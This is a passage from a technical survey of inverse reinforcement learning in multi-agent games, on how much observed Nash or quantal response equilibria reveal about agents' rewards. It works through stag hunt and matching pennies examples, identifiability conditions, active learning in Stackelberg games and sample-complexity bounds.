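For two agents with ten actions each and a single state, the equilibrium leaves 91 of the 100 dimensions of each agent's reward function undetermined. In the stag hunt Markov game, which has four states and two actions per agent, it leaves 12 of 16. Freihaut and Ramponi similarly note that the reward function has |S||A||B| entries, while the two policies supply only |S||A| and |S||B| conditions. They conclude that without further assumptions about the game, an observer can identify only the average reward.

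The average reward describes an agent's incentives against one policy of the others. An observer of the hunters at λ = 1 learns that stag pays 2.76 more than hare to a hunter whose partner hunts stag 94% of the time, but not what either hunter would do with a different partner. The payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1) and (4.2, 0, 0, 20) both give a difference of 2.76 against the current partner. Against a partner who hunts stag half the time, stag would pay 1 more than hare under the first and 7.9 less under the second.

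With several states, even the average reward isn't fully determined, because an agent's choices depend on the sum of the current reward and the value of the next state. In the example where the hunters play once and then stay for good in a stag, hare or mismatch state, with γ = 0.9, each hunts stag 85% of the time at λ = 5.

Both hunters now sometimes hunt hare, so the reward of the hare state, which was unconstrained when they always hunted stag, enters the equation. Raising that reward from 1 to 100 per step adds 0.9 × 99/(1 − 0.9) = 891 to the value of hunting hare together, and the observed behaviour would no longer be an equilibrium. The observer can make it an equilibrium again by lowering D, the immediate payoff, from 1 to −890. This trade-off is another case of the freedom of the state potential, which a second environment or a second opponent can reduce.

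### Recovering the stag hunt

The February 2025 preprint gives an example in which the equations determine more. It assumes a symmetric game, in which both hunters have the same payoffs, and hunters 1 and 2 are observed to hunt stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. The preprint gives their temperatures as 0.5 and 1, but 0.5 fits only as an inverse temperature. Because hunter 2 hunts stag 89% of the time, hunter 1's expected payoff is 4 × 0.89 − 1 = 2.56 higher from stag than from hare. Her log-odds of hunting stag are log(0.78/0.22) ≈ 1.27, so her temperature must be about 2.56/1.27 ≈ 2.

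With temperatures of 2 and 1, the two equations are

0.89 (A − B) − 0.11 (D − C) = 2 log(0.78/0.22) ≈ 2.53,

0.78 (A − B) − 0.22 (D − C) = log(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09.

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives A − B ≈ 2.97, and substituting back gives D − C ≈ 1.03. The true values are 3 and 1, and the errors come from rounding the probabilities. (The preprint gives B − A = 3, which has the wrong sign.) The observer has recovered the whole game, up to the harmless constants.

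Two assumptions make this possible. One is that the temperatures differ. If both were 1, both hunters would hunt stag 94% of the time and both equations would be 0.94 (A − B) − 0.06 (D − C) = 2.76. The solutions would form a line in the plane of A − B and D − C, as they do for the mixed Nash equilibrium, but this line doesn't pass through the origin.

The other is symmetry. Without it, each hunter has her own A − B and D − C, and the observer has two equations for four unknowns. The preprint concludes that payoffs like those of the two altered stag hunts are no longer possible. That holds for the symmetric game, but not when each hunter may have her own payoffs:

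| | Hunter 1's multiple | Hunter 2's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First altered game, (2, 0, 0, −1) | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Second altered game, (2, 2, −1, −10) | 2.56 | 1.06 |

If the observer multiplies the hunters' payoffs by these numbers, both altered games fit the observed probabilities exactly. In the first game, for instance, hunter 1 gets 0.89 × 2 + 0.11 × 1 = 1.89 more from stag than from hare, and 1.34 × 1.89 = 2.53. Multiplying a hunter's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change her best replies, so both hunting hare is still not a Nash equilibrium of the first game, and the mismatches are still Nash equilibria of the second. A bound on payoff size would exclude the second game, in which hunter 1 loses about 26 if both hunt hare, but not the first.

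### Full support, a known temperature and uniqueness

Freihaut and Ramponi say quantal response observations help because demonstrators who randomize explore the environment better and because the equilibrium selection problem goes away. We can see what each effect contributes by comparing what different observations determine about agent 1 in a one-shot game where both agents have ten actions.

| Observation | Dimension of agent 1's feasible set |
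|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 100 |
| Nash equilibrium in which agent 1 plays all ten actions | 91 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ unknown | 92 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ known | 91 |

Most of the reduction in dimension comes from full support, meaning that agent 1 plays every action. A Nash equilibrium with full support also gives nine equalities, so assuming logit play does not reduce the dimension further. Logit play does guarantee full support, though, while Nash demonstrators may always take the same action.

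A known temperature fixes the scale of the rewards, which the Nash assumption leaves open. Doubling the rewards would make the agents less random than the observer saw them to be, and zero rewards would make them play uniformly. If she doesn't know λ, she can recover ratios between payoff differences but not their size. (The table assumes that play isn't uniform. If it is, all the differences are zero and the dimension is 91 either way.)

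With only two actions there are no ratios to recover, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature learns very little. If two hunters hunt stag 94% of the time, she can conclude only that A − B is greater than about 0.06 × (D − C). This half-plane is hardly more informative than the condition A ≥ B from a pure Nash equilibrium. The accuracy of her answer therefore depends on her value for λ, which she usually has to assume.

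These calculations don't assume that the equilibrium is unique, and having several can help. At λ = 0.2 the symmetric stag hunt has three equilibria. An observer who saw two of them separately would have two different equations, enough to solve for A − B and D − C from data at a single temperature.

However, uniqueness matters for how people use the data and the rewards. Suppose that at λ = 0.2, half the pairs in a recording play the equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag, and half play the one in which they almost always hunt hare. In the pooled data, each hunter hunts stag 50.4% of the time. An observer who treats this as one equilibrium computes the extra payoff from stag as 0.2 × log(0.504/0.496) ≈ 0.003, while the true payoffs give 4 × 0.504 − 1 ≈ 1.02, so she would rule out the true rewards. If the game had a single equilibrium, all pairs with the same temperature would play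 it, and she could safely pool their data.

Maximum likelihood estimation has the same problem. It looks for the rewards that make the recorded behaviour most probable, so each candidate reward must imply a single probability for the data. At λ = 0.2 and with the true payoffs, the probability that both hunters hunt stag on a given day is almost 100%, about 3% or less than 0.01%, depending on the equilibrium. The likelihood therefore has no definite value until the analyst adds a rule for choosing an equilibrium. She can do without such a rule by calculating each hunter's response to the partner's observed action frequencies, but this again requires knowing that all the data come from one equilibrium.

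To predict what newly trained agents will do, the observer needs the recovered game to have a unique equilibrium, and uniqueness in the true game doesn't guarantee that. Suppose no reward exceeds Rmax in size and λ is above the general threshold for uniqueness, which is Rmax in a one-shot game with two agents. Then every reward in the feasible set gives a game with only one quantal response equilibrium, which must be the observed behaviour. Agents trained at the same temperature will reproduce that behaviour whichever of these rewards the observer picks, as long as the environment stays the same.

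### Uniform play

The smallest example has two agents with two actions each, and both agents play each action half the time. Since both actions are equally likely, the log-odds are 0, and the equation for agent 1 is

R(1,1) + R(1,2) = R(2,1) + R(2,2),

whatever the temperature. In matching pennies, agent 1 gets k if the two choose the same action and −k if they don't, and agent 2 gets the opposite. Both sides of the equation are then 0, so matching pennies is feasible. So is the coordination game in which both agents get k for matching and −k for mismatching, the game in which both want to mismatch, and the game in which every reward is 0.

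Under matching pennies, uniform play is the only quantal response equilibrium at every temperature, because the game is zero-sum. In the coordination game, if the other agent plays action 1 with probability x, choosing action 1 pays 2k(2x − 1) more than choosing action 2. The equilibria in which both agents play action 1 with the same probability therefore satisfy

λ log(x/(1 − x)) = 2k(2x − 1).

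The game in the previous section that paid 2 for matching and 0 otherwise had three equilibria when λ was below 1. The incentives here are k times as strong, so there are three equilibria when λ is below k. At k = 2λ, they are x ≈ 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

An observer who has watched agents play matching pennies may pick the coordination game from the feasible set, even if she knows the temperature and the policies exactly and the true game has only one equilibrium. Agents trained on her reward at k = 2λ may then learn to play action 1 with probability 0.98. In the true game, agent 2 wants to mismatch and could gain about 1.9k per round by always playing action 2 instead. If the agents repeat the game with γ = 0.9, the Nash imitation gap is about 19k. The gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the same rate as in Freihaut and Ramponi's negative result for a single observed Nash equilibrium.

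Behaviour doesn't have to be uniform for this to happen. The payoffs (4.2, 0, 0, 20) from earlier fit two hunters who hunt stag 94% of the time at λ = 1, but these payoffs also have another quantal response equilibrium, in which both hunters almost always hunt hare. The true payoffs have no such equilibrium at that temperature. In any two-by-two game, the line of feasible payoffs extends without limit towards stronger coordination, and only a bound on the rewards or some knowledge of the game's structure limits it.

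*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies the inverse problem for entropy-regularized two-player zero-sum Markov games, where the quantal response equilibrium is unique, and defines the identified reward set in terms of that equilibrium. One of its aims is to recover rewards from recorded sales so that the reconstructed equilibrium strategies match market behavior. The observer in this setting knows that the agents' interests are opposed, so she can discard the coordination game. Every reward profile left in her set has a single equilibrium, so the strategies she reconstructs are the ones she observed.

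### The experiment with quantal response demonstrators

Freihaut and Ramponi test whether quantal response observations lead to better rewards in the game from their proof, which has two ways of matching. The design is the same as in their experiment with Nash demonstrators, except that they compute a quantal response equilibrium for the starting state. To find it, they hold one agent's policy fixed, compute the other agent's expected rewards, update that agent's policy, and repeat until neither policy changes.

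They report that no new pure equilibria arose with quantal response demonstrators, and that the recovered rewards correlated significantly better with the true rewards than they did when the demonstrators played Nash equilibria. They measure correlation with Pearson's coefficient, which shows how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only the rankings. The results appear in bar charts without printed values, but the correlation axis is marked only up to 0.6, so even the better rewards were far from a perfect match.

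As in the Nash experiment, the appendix does not specify how the inverse algorithm picks a feasible reward. The uniform-play example and the daily stag hunt at λ = 1 both show why this matters. Lemma 3.6 lets the observer choose which reward to solve for. If she draws C and D at random between −1 and 1 for each hunter and solves for A − B, the result is always between 2.8 and 3.1. A mismatch is therefore never an equilibrium, so the recovered rewards add no new pure equilibria.

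If she instead draws A and B at random and solves for D − C, then C exceeds D by between 15 and 78. Each hunter now prefers stag when her partner hunts hare, and half the time she also prefers hare when her partner hunts stag. If both hunters have this second preference, both mismatches are new pure equilibria. If only one has it, the only new equilibrium is the one where that hunter hunts hare and the other hunts stag. The average number of new pure equilibria is therefore 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1. Requiring all payoffs to lie between −3 and 3 would exclude these rewards, because A − B must then be at least 2.5.

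The result also depends on the temperature, which the paper doesn't report. In the starting state, matching on a₁ gives the agents rewards of 3 and 2, and matching on a₂ gives them 2 and 3. If λ = 0.5 and the agents settle near both choosing a₁, they choose it with probabilities of about 0.997 and 0.98. With rewards between −3 and 3, the equations then imply that each agent prefers a₁ by at least 1.9 when the other chooses a₁. No feasible reward then makes a mismatch an equilibrium, so the reported result holds regardless of the rule the algorithm uses.

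At λ = 5, the agents choose a₁ with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, which is close to uniform play. The equation for agent 1 is

0.48 [R(a₁, a₁) − R(a₂, a₁)] − 0.52 [R(a₂, a₂) − R(a₁, a₂)] = 5 log(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.40.

Agent 1's true rewards satisfy her equation, since 0.48 × 3 − 0.52 × 2 = 0.40. But so do rewards of 0 whenever the agents match, 3 for choosing a₁ against a₂, and about 2.4 for choosing a₂ against a₁. The mirror image of these rewards satisfies agent 2's equation. Under these rewards both agents want to mismatch, and both mismatched outcomes become pure Nash equilibria. The rewards also stay within the range of the true ones, so a bound on their size doesn't rule them out.

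The low-temperature result also depends partly on the game. When each agent strictly prefers a₁ against a₁, the only other possible pure equilibrium is both choosing a₂, which is already an equilibrium of the true game. In the stag hunt without hares, where the payoffs are (3, 0, 1, 0) and both hunting stag is the only equilibrium, the hunters hunt stag about 95% of the time at λ = 1. The payoffs (2, −1.11, 0, 1) also fit this behaviour, but they make both hunting hare a new pure Nash equilibrium.

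The correlations are harder to interpret, because correlation ignores the scale of the rewards but is sensitive to changes that don't affect behaviour. Subtracting 3 from both payoffs against a partner who hunts stag turns the true payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1) into (0, −3, 0, 1). Every best reply stays the same, but the Pearson correlation with the true payoffs is only 0.41. The first altered game, (2, 0, 0, −1), in which both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium, has a correlation of 0.75 with the true payoffs. Comparing A − B and D − C instead would rank the two games correctly, because the subtraction leaves both differences unchanged, while D − C has the wrong sign in the altered game.

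## Observations and payoff structure that narrow the set further

In each state, a quantal response equilibrium gives an observer one equation for each of an agent's actions, but the agent has a separate reward for each joint action. The observer can collect more equations by watching the agent in other environments or against other opponents, or can assume a payoff structure with fewer unknowns.

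### Two environments

The idea of collecting more equations comes from single-agent work. Freihaut and Ramponi credit *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) with conditions under which the behaviour of an entropy-regularized agent determines its reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) later simplified these conditions.

For a single agent with policy π, the averaged equation of the previous section becomes

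r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

In one environment, any function V gives a feasible reward, so |S| numbers stay free. Now suppose the observer watches agents with the same reward in two environments, which may differ in their transition probabilities and discount factors. Each environment has its own value function, but both must give the same reward:

λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′).

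These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Their rank is always below 2|S|, because adding c/(1 − γ₁) to V₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to V₂ adds c to both sides of every equation. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the observer knows the reward up to a constant. If the rank is lower, some rewards that differ by more than a constant fit both environments.

The robot in the hall with two doors illustrates the condition. Under the shaped reward from the first section, it would go right after the builder swapped the corridors, so an observer who sees it still going left can reject that reward.

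With three states, the required rank is 5, but the two houses give only 4. The observer can still add one constant to both rewards in the hall and another to all rewards in the rooms. This doesn't change the robot's behavior in either house, since the robot leaves the hall immediately and never returns, but it could in a house where the robot can linger. The rank would reach 5 if, for example, the robot could also walk back to the hall and the doors of the second house jammed half the time.

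### Varying the opponent in a one-shot game

In a game, a new opponent can supply new equations without a new environment. Let agent 1 have rewards R(a, b) and a known temperature λ, and let a₁ be any one of her actions. If her opponent plays ν and she gives the logit response μ, then

Σ ν(b) [R(a, b) − R(a₁, b)] = λ log(μ(a)/μ(a₁)) for every action a, summing over b.

For a given a, the unknowns are the |B| differences in square brackets, one for each opponent action, and each opponent gives one equation. If the observer sees agent 1 respond to |B| opponents whose policies are linearly independent, meaning that no policy is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have exactly one solution. The observer then knows how agent 1's actions compare against each opponent action, and agent 1's reward is determined up to a term f(b) that doesn't depend on its own action. In a one-shot game, this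 term doesn't affect which actions agent 1 prefers.

With fewer independent opponents, some pattern of reward differences averages to zero against all of them, so the observations don't determine it. In the ten-by-ten game, each independent opponent removes nine dimensions from agent 1's feasible set. One opponent leaves 91 dimensions, two leave 82, and ten leave only the 10 harmless dimensions.

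In the stag hunt, an observer needs to see a hunter with two different partners to recover the payoff differences A − B and D − C. At λ = 1, a hunter whose partner hunts stag 94% of the time does so 94% of the time herself, which gives 0.94 (A − B) − 0.06 (D − C) = 2.76. With a partner who hunts stag half the time, she hunts stag 73% of the time, which gives 0.5 (A − B) − 0.5 (D − C) = 1. Solving the two equations gives the true values, A − B = 3 and D − C = 1. The second observation rules out payoffs such as (4.2, 0, 0, 20), which fit the first but would have her hunt stag with the second partner on about one day in 2,700.

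Only agent 1 has to respond to her opponent, so the opponent can play any strategy and need not be in equilibrium. The symmetric stag hunt with two temperatures in the previous section worked the same way, because the two hunters had the same payoffs and faced different partners.

The two partners' probabilities of hunting stag also need to be far enough apart. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that (A − B) + (D − C) equals the change in the hunter's payoff difference divided by the change in her partner's probability of hunting stag. The true value of this sum is 4. An error of 0.1 in the change in payoff difference shifts the estimate by about 0.2 if the second partner hunts stag half the time, but by 2.5 if the second partner hunts stag 90% of the time.

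### Varying the opponent in a Markov game

In a game with several states, a new opponent changes both agent 1's average reward and the transition probabilities she faces. Freihaut and Ramponi use the change in transition probabilities in their Theorem 4.1. They average the transition probabilities over the play of each of two opponents, ν₁ and ν₂, and treat the results as the two environments of the single-agent theorem. If agent 1's average reward is the same against both opponents, the observer can recover it up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. They suggest that varying the opponent can be less restrictive than requiring a new environment.

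The premise about the average reward is demanding. It requires

Σ [ν₁(b | s) − ν₂(b | s)] R(s, a, b) = 0 for every state s and every action a, summing over b.

If the opponent has two actions, this holds only when agent 1 gets the same reward whichever one the opponent takes, at least in the states where the two opponents behave differently. The stag hunt doesn't meet this requirement, since hunting stag earns 2.82 on average with the first partner above and 1.5 with the second. With more actions, the terms can also cancel by coincidence, or because the opponents differ only in how they divide their play among actions that give agent 1 the same reward. The natural case is a game in which the opponent's action affects the next state but not agent 1's current reward.

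We can treat the robot's builder as such an opponent, who decides each time whether to swap the corridors. The two houses then correspond to a builder who never swaps them and one who always does. If the observer assumes that the robot doesn't care about the swapping itself, she reaches the same conclusion as before.

Without this assumption, she can't exclude the following reward: −8 for going left and 0 for going right when the corridors are in their usual place, 1 for going left and −9 for going right when they are swapped, and 1 for each step in room L. This is the true reward with a state potential added. Since a potential never changes an agent's response, this reward fits the robot's behaviour against every possible opponent. As long as the transition rule and the discount factor stay the same, no number of opponents can rule out an added state potential. The theorem rules it out by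 assumption, because the reward above depends on the swapping and so has different averages against the two opponents.

The data provide a partial check of the premise. If 2|S| − 1 of the |S||A| equations are independent, the other |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 must agree with them. With two actions per state, only one equation is left as a check, so many false premises would pass.

### Rewards that split into one term per agent

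The other route is to reduce the number of unknowns. Freihaut and Ramponi consider linearly separable rewards, in which agent 1's reward is the sum of a term for her own action and a term for her opponent's:

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b).

If rewards are separable in a one-shot game, what agent 1 gains by switching actions doesn't depend on her opponent's action. A single observation then determines R_A up to a constant, and R_B doesn't affect her choice. But each agent also has an action that is best whatever the other does, so the assumption excludes coordination games. A stag hunt is separable only if A − B = C − D, but the true payoffs give A − B = 3 and C − D = −1. In a Markov game, agents with separable rewards can still have a reason to coordinate, because their joint action may lead to a better state.

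For Markov games, Proposition 4.3 gives two conditions under which observations from two games identify the reward up to a constant. In the first, agent 1 faces the same opponent under different transition probabilities. The average of R_B is then the same in both games and cancels, which leaves the single-agent equations and their rank condition, 2|S| − 1. These equations determine agent 1's average reward against that opponent. They don't determine R_B, because the observer can offset any change to it by adding a function of the state to R_A. So she still can't predict how agent 1 would respond to an opponent who behaves differently.

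In the second case, where the opponents differ, the proposition fixes R_B(s, b₀) = 0 for one action b₀ and requires a rank of 2|S|(|B| + 1) − 1. The system can't reach that rank. In all the equations for a state s, R_B appears only through one number, the difference between its averages under the two opponents. R_B therefore adds at most |S| to the rank, and V₁ and V₂ add at most 2|S|. For a game the size of the stag hunt Markov game, with four states and two actions per agent, the rank can't exceed 12, but the proposition requires 23.

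From two opponents, the observer thus learns at most one number per state about R_B, which has |B| − 1 unknowns per state once R_B(s, b₀) is fixed. Even when |B| = 2, R_B is still ambiguous, because she can add one constant to the average reward against the first opponent and a different constant to the average against the second without changing either response. She needs |B| independent opponents to get enough equations for R_B, and at least one more to relate these constants to each other.

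### Zero-sum games with known features

If an observer knows that a two-agent game is zero-sum, both agents' behaviour is evidence about the same payoff matrix. In a ten-by-ten game, that matrix has 100 unknown entries and each agent's behaviour gives 9 equations, so 82 of the 100 dimensions remain undetermined. Without the zero-sum assumption, the two agents' payoffs have 200 unknowns, and the same 18 equations leave 182 dimensions undetermined.

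*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* adds a second assumption, that agent 1's payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the joint action:

Q(a, b) = θ₁φ₁(a, b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a, b).

Here Q is the payoff itself, and the d weights are unknown. If the players have m and n actions, the logit formulas give m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights, and the solution is unique if and only if the system has rank d. Uniqueness in the ten-by-ten game therefore requires at most 18 features. It also requires that no combination of the features be constant over all joint actions, since adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change behaviour.

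Take the zero-sum game from the section on uniqueness and add 1 to each of the row agent's payoffs, so that she gets 3 if both agents play their first action, 2 if both play their second, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the observer knows that mismatches pay 0 and wants the other two payoffs, θ₁ and θ₂. At λ = 1, the row agent plays her first action with probability p ≈ 0.489 and the column agent with probability q ≈ 0.391. The equations are

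0.391 θ₁ − 0.609 θ₂ = log(0.489/0.511) ≈ −0.044,

0.489 θ₁ − 0.511 θ₂ = −log(0.391/0.609) ≈ 0.443.

They give θ₁ ≈ 2.98 and θ₂ ≈ 1.99, which are correct up to rounding. The method works here because the two agents play their first actions with different probabilities, so the determinant of the system, p − q, is nonzero.

In matching pennies, the rank condition fails even if the stake k is the only unknown. Both agents play uniformly whatever k is, so the coefficient of k is 0 in both equations and the rank is 0.

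When the rank is too low for a unique answer, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* uses a feasible set, which contains every weight vector that satisfies the equations and has squared length at most a bound M. In matching pennies, this is every k with k² ≤ M, including negative values, for which agent 1 wants to mismatch. From a finite recording, the paper estimates this set with a confidence set, so that the answer covers all plausible weights. If someone needs one answer, the paper suggests the shortest weight vector. For matching pennies that is k = 0, which makes both agents indifferent to the outcome.

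The same approach extends to zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of stages, provided the rewards, transition probabilities and action values are all linear in the same d features. At each stage, one weight vector describes the action values in every state, so the observer can combine the equations from all states. She recovers the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the action values. The weights are unique only if no combination of features depends on the state alone, a condition that also removes the freedom to add a state potential. The recovered rewards therefore depend heavily on the observer's choice of features.

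### Choosing what to observe

An observer who is one of the players can choose the policy that the other player responds to, rather than rely on the opponents in a recording. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this in a repeated Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader knows her own payoffs but not the follower's. The follower gives a logit response with a known temperature, and the leader sees which action he takes.

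The leader wants to commit to a good policy, so she doesn't need the follower's exact rewards. Bergerault and colleagues measure success by the Stackelberg sub-optimality. The leader commits to the policy that would be best if her estimate of the follower's rewards were right, and the sub-optimality is how much less she earns than with the best commitment under his true rewards. An error in her estimate that doesn't change the follower's responses, such as a term that depends only on the leader's action, doesn't reduce what she earns.

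They first show that watching a single policy can be insufficient. In their construction, the leader and the follower have two actions each, and the leader earns 1 when the follower plays b₁ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that during the observations she plays a₁ half the time. If she later plays a₁ with probability q, one possible follower gains q − 1/2 by playing b₁ instead of b₂, and another gains 1/2 − q. At λ = 1, the followers play b₁ with these probabilities:

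| Leader's probability of playing a₁ | First follower | Second follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

At q = 1/2, both followers choose between their actions with equal probability, so even infinitely many observations can't distinguish them. The leader should commit to a₁ against the first and to a₂ against the second. If she guesses wrong she loses 0.24, and if she keeps to q = 1/2 she loses 0.12 against either. More generally, for any fixed policy there is a pair of followers like this. No method that observes only the responses to that policy can guarantee, with probability above 1/2, a loss below a constant that depends only on the temperature. At λ = 1 this constant is about 0.08. The proof tailors the followers to the policy, so a fixed policy need not fail in every game. In this game, observing the responses to one other policy is enough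 to distinguish the two followers.

A leader who can commit to each of her actions in turn has all the independent opponents that a one-shot game requires. Trying every action equally often may waste observations, though, so Bergerault and colleagues let the data guide the choice. They assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After a warm-up phase, the algorithm repeats three steps:

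1. It computes the weights that make the follower's past actions most probable.
2. It picks the leader policy from which it expects to learn the most about the weights that are still uncertain.
3. It observes the follower's response and adds it to the data.

The second step uses the Fisher information, which in this model is the variance of the features across the follower's actions, divided by λ². A policy is informative if it makes the follower choose between actions with different features and he doesn't almost always choose the same one. The algorithm weights this information by how poorly the earlier observations cover each direction.

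After K rounds following the warm-up, the sub-optimality is with high probability at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and the reward scale. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no algorithm, even one that adapts its policies as it goes, can do better than order √(d/K) in every game. Their hard case has d leader actions, only one of which gives the follower a slight reason to do what the leader wants. The leader has to find that action, but K rounds allow only about K/d tries of each.

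The two bounds depend on K in the same way and differ by a factor of √d. The paper also states an upper bound of order √(d/K) for the expected sub-optimality, which would close the gap, and attributes it to a standard reduction from the high-probability result. That reduction alone would keep the factor d, so the claim needs a further argument.

The warm-up can be very long. Its length grows in proportion to e^(2S/λ), where S bounds the size of the weight vector, because a follower with a low temperature rarely takes his worse actions and so reveals little about them.

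### The anti-poaching experiment

Bergerault and colleagues test the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from recorded elephant movements. The rangers move first by choosing probabilities for 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher responds by choosing one of 23 locations. His reward depends on three features: the location's patrol coverage, its value to him, and the product of the two. Under the true weights, full coverage removes two-thirds of a location's value.

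The experiments compare the algorithm with five baselines. In two of them, the rangers also commit to a patrol policy, but it is chosen at random, either in each round or once at the start. The other three use observations of demonstrators who already play an equilibrium. One of these estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from responses to the rangers' optimal policy, and another solves the linear equations for the poacher alone. The third is the zero-sum method from *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, which also uses the rangers' actions and so has twice as many observations.

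Averaged over 50 runs, the active algorithm matched or beat all the baselines. On the objective the rangers had during training, the maximum likelihood method with a fixed equilibrium came close to the active algorithm. The active algorithm had a clearer advantage when the rangers reused the estimated weights for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular areas. These objectives call for different patrols, and data on the poacher's response to just one patrol policy provide less evidence of how he would respond to them.

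The experiment tests how fast the methods learn, not whether a fixed policy can make learning impossible. With 23 locations, the responses to one patrol policy give 22 equations for three weights, which is normally enough to determine them. The simulated poacher also follows the assumed model exactly, with a known temperature of about 0.46, and treats each round separately. A real poacher who expected the rangers to learn from his choices might have a reason to mislead them.

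The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this experiment either. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the formula for the warm-up gives roughly 100,000 rounds, but the experiment used 50 or none. The main comparison used 1,600 observed poacher actions. The warm-up made little difference to the results.

A smaller synthetic game shows more directly how choosing the leader's policy can help. The follower has one unknown weight, and only one of the leader's m actions affects the follower's payoffs. The active algorithm learned the weight quickly and the random baselines did not, and the difference grew with m. The effect is large because, with ten actions, a leader who always plays the informative one gets about 40 times as much Fisher information per round as a leader who mixes evenly. In a game with changing states, the leader would also have to steer play towards informative states,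 a problem Bergerault and colleagues leave open.

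## Estimating the reward set from a finite number of demonstrations

Unlike rangers who choose their patrols, an observer with a recording can't choose which responses she sees. Because the recording is finite, she can only estimate the demonstrators' policies from the frequencies of their actions. The simplest method is to treat these frequencies as the true policies and compute the feasible set from them. To say how many observations a good estimate requires, we need a measure of how far the estimated set is from the true one.

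### The distance between two sets

Let the distance between two reward functions be the largest difference between their entries. The Hausdorff distance between the true set 𝓡 and the estimated set 𝓡̂ is then the larger of two numbers:

- how far a reward in 𝓡 can be from the nearest reward in 𝓡̂, which is large if the estimate misses rewards that belong in the set;
- how far a reward in 𝓡̂ can be from the nearest reward in 𝓡, which is large if the estimate contains rewards that don't belong.

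It would be easy to make either number zero on its own. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and both hunters always hunt stag, so the true set is A ≥ B. An observer who returns every possible payoff table misses nothing, but includes A = −1, B = 1, which is at distance 1 from the nearest feasible payoffs, A = B = 0. An observer who returns only the zero reward includes nothing false, but misses A = 1, B = −1, which is at distance 1 from the zero reward.

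Freihaut and Ramponi also use a two-sided criterion, but they measure the Nash imitation gap instead of the distance between rewards. For every true reward, the estimated set must contain a reward whose equilibria all have a gap of at most ε under the true one. For every estimated reward, there must be a true reward under which the estimated reward's equilibria have a gap of at most ε. They add the second requirement to rule out an estimator that returns every reward.

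As stated, the error criterion doesn't ensure that the estimated reward set is close to the true one. The zero reward is always in the true set, and no agent gains by deviating under it, so every estimated reward passes. A set with a single reward can also pass. If the equilibrium is pure and the observer knows it, she can return only the reward function that rewards each agent for her observed actions. The observed equilibrium is then the only one, and its gap is 0 under every true reward. However, the paper's proofs bound the distance between individual rewards, and neither of these estimates would satisfy such a bound.

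Even a perfect estimate of the feasible reward set does not remove the earlier ambiguity, because an observer of matching pennies may still pick the coordination game from the set.

### Rare actions in Nash play

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* determines how many observations are needed to estimate the feasible payoff set in one-shot games with two players, n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. The observer sees independent draws from the players' fixed strategies and must return a set within Hausdorff distance ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

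If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no fixed number of observations is always enough to estimate the reward set accurately. If the hunter hunts hare one day in a thousand and his partner always hunts stag, then A = B, but a recording of 500 days has probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 of containing no hare. The observer would then conclude A ≥ B, a set at distance 1 from the true one. To reduce the risk of this mistake to 5%, she needs about 3,000 days. If the hunter hunts hare one day in a million, she needs about 3 million, and she can't tell from the recording which case she is in.

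The paper gives two ways out. One is to assume that every action a player uses has at least some known probability π_min. The other is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than α by deviating. The required numbers of observations, up to constants and logarithms, are:

| Assumption about play | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | no finite number is enough |
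| Exact equilibrium, every action used has probability at least π_min | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Approximate equilibrium with tolerance α | (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) |

The rates are the same for zero-sum and general payoffs, and no method can improve on them in the worst case. For approximate equilibria, the proof that no method can do better covers only ε up to about 1/√n. A simple procedure achieves these rates by computing the observed frequencies and returning all payoffs that make those frequencies an equilibrium.

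In the middle row, the first term is the number of demonstrations needed to see every action that the players use, and the second is the number needed to estimate the probabilities of those actions. The second term grows with n, even though each payoff table has n² entries, because the reward set depends on the data only through the two strategies.

The upper bound for exact equilibria is proved by adjusting the true payoffs to fit the estimated equilibrium. Suppose the hunters play the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag a quarter of the time, but the observer estimates 27% for one of them. Against this estimate, the other hunter's true payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1) give 0.81 for stag and 0.73 for hare, so they don't belong to the estimated set. Subtracting 0.08 from both stag payoffs gives (2.92, 0, −0.08, 1), which makes her indifferent again, so the estimated set contains a reward within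 0.08 of the true one. In general, the proof lowers the payoffs of the actions a player uses until each is worth only as much as the worst of them, and lowers the payoffs of her unused actions so that none of them becomes better. It then rescales the payoffs slightly to keep them between −1 and 1. The change is proportional to the error in the opponent's estimated strategy. The same argument in reverse shows that every reward in the estimated set is close to a true one.

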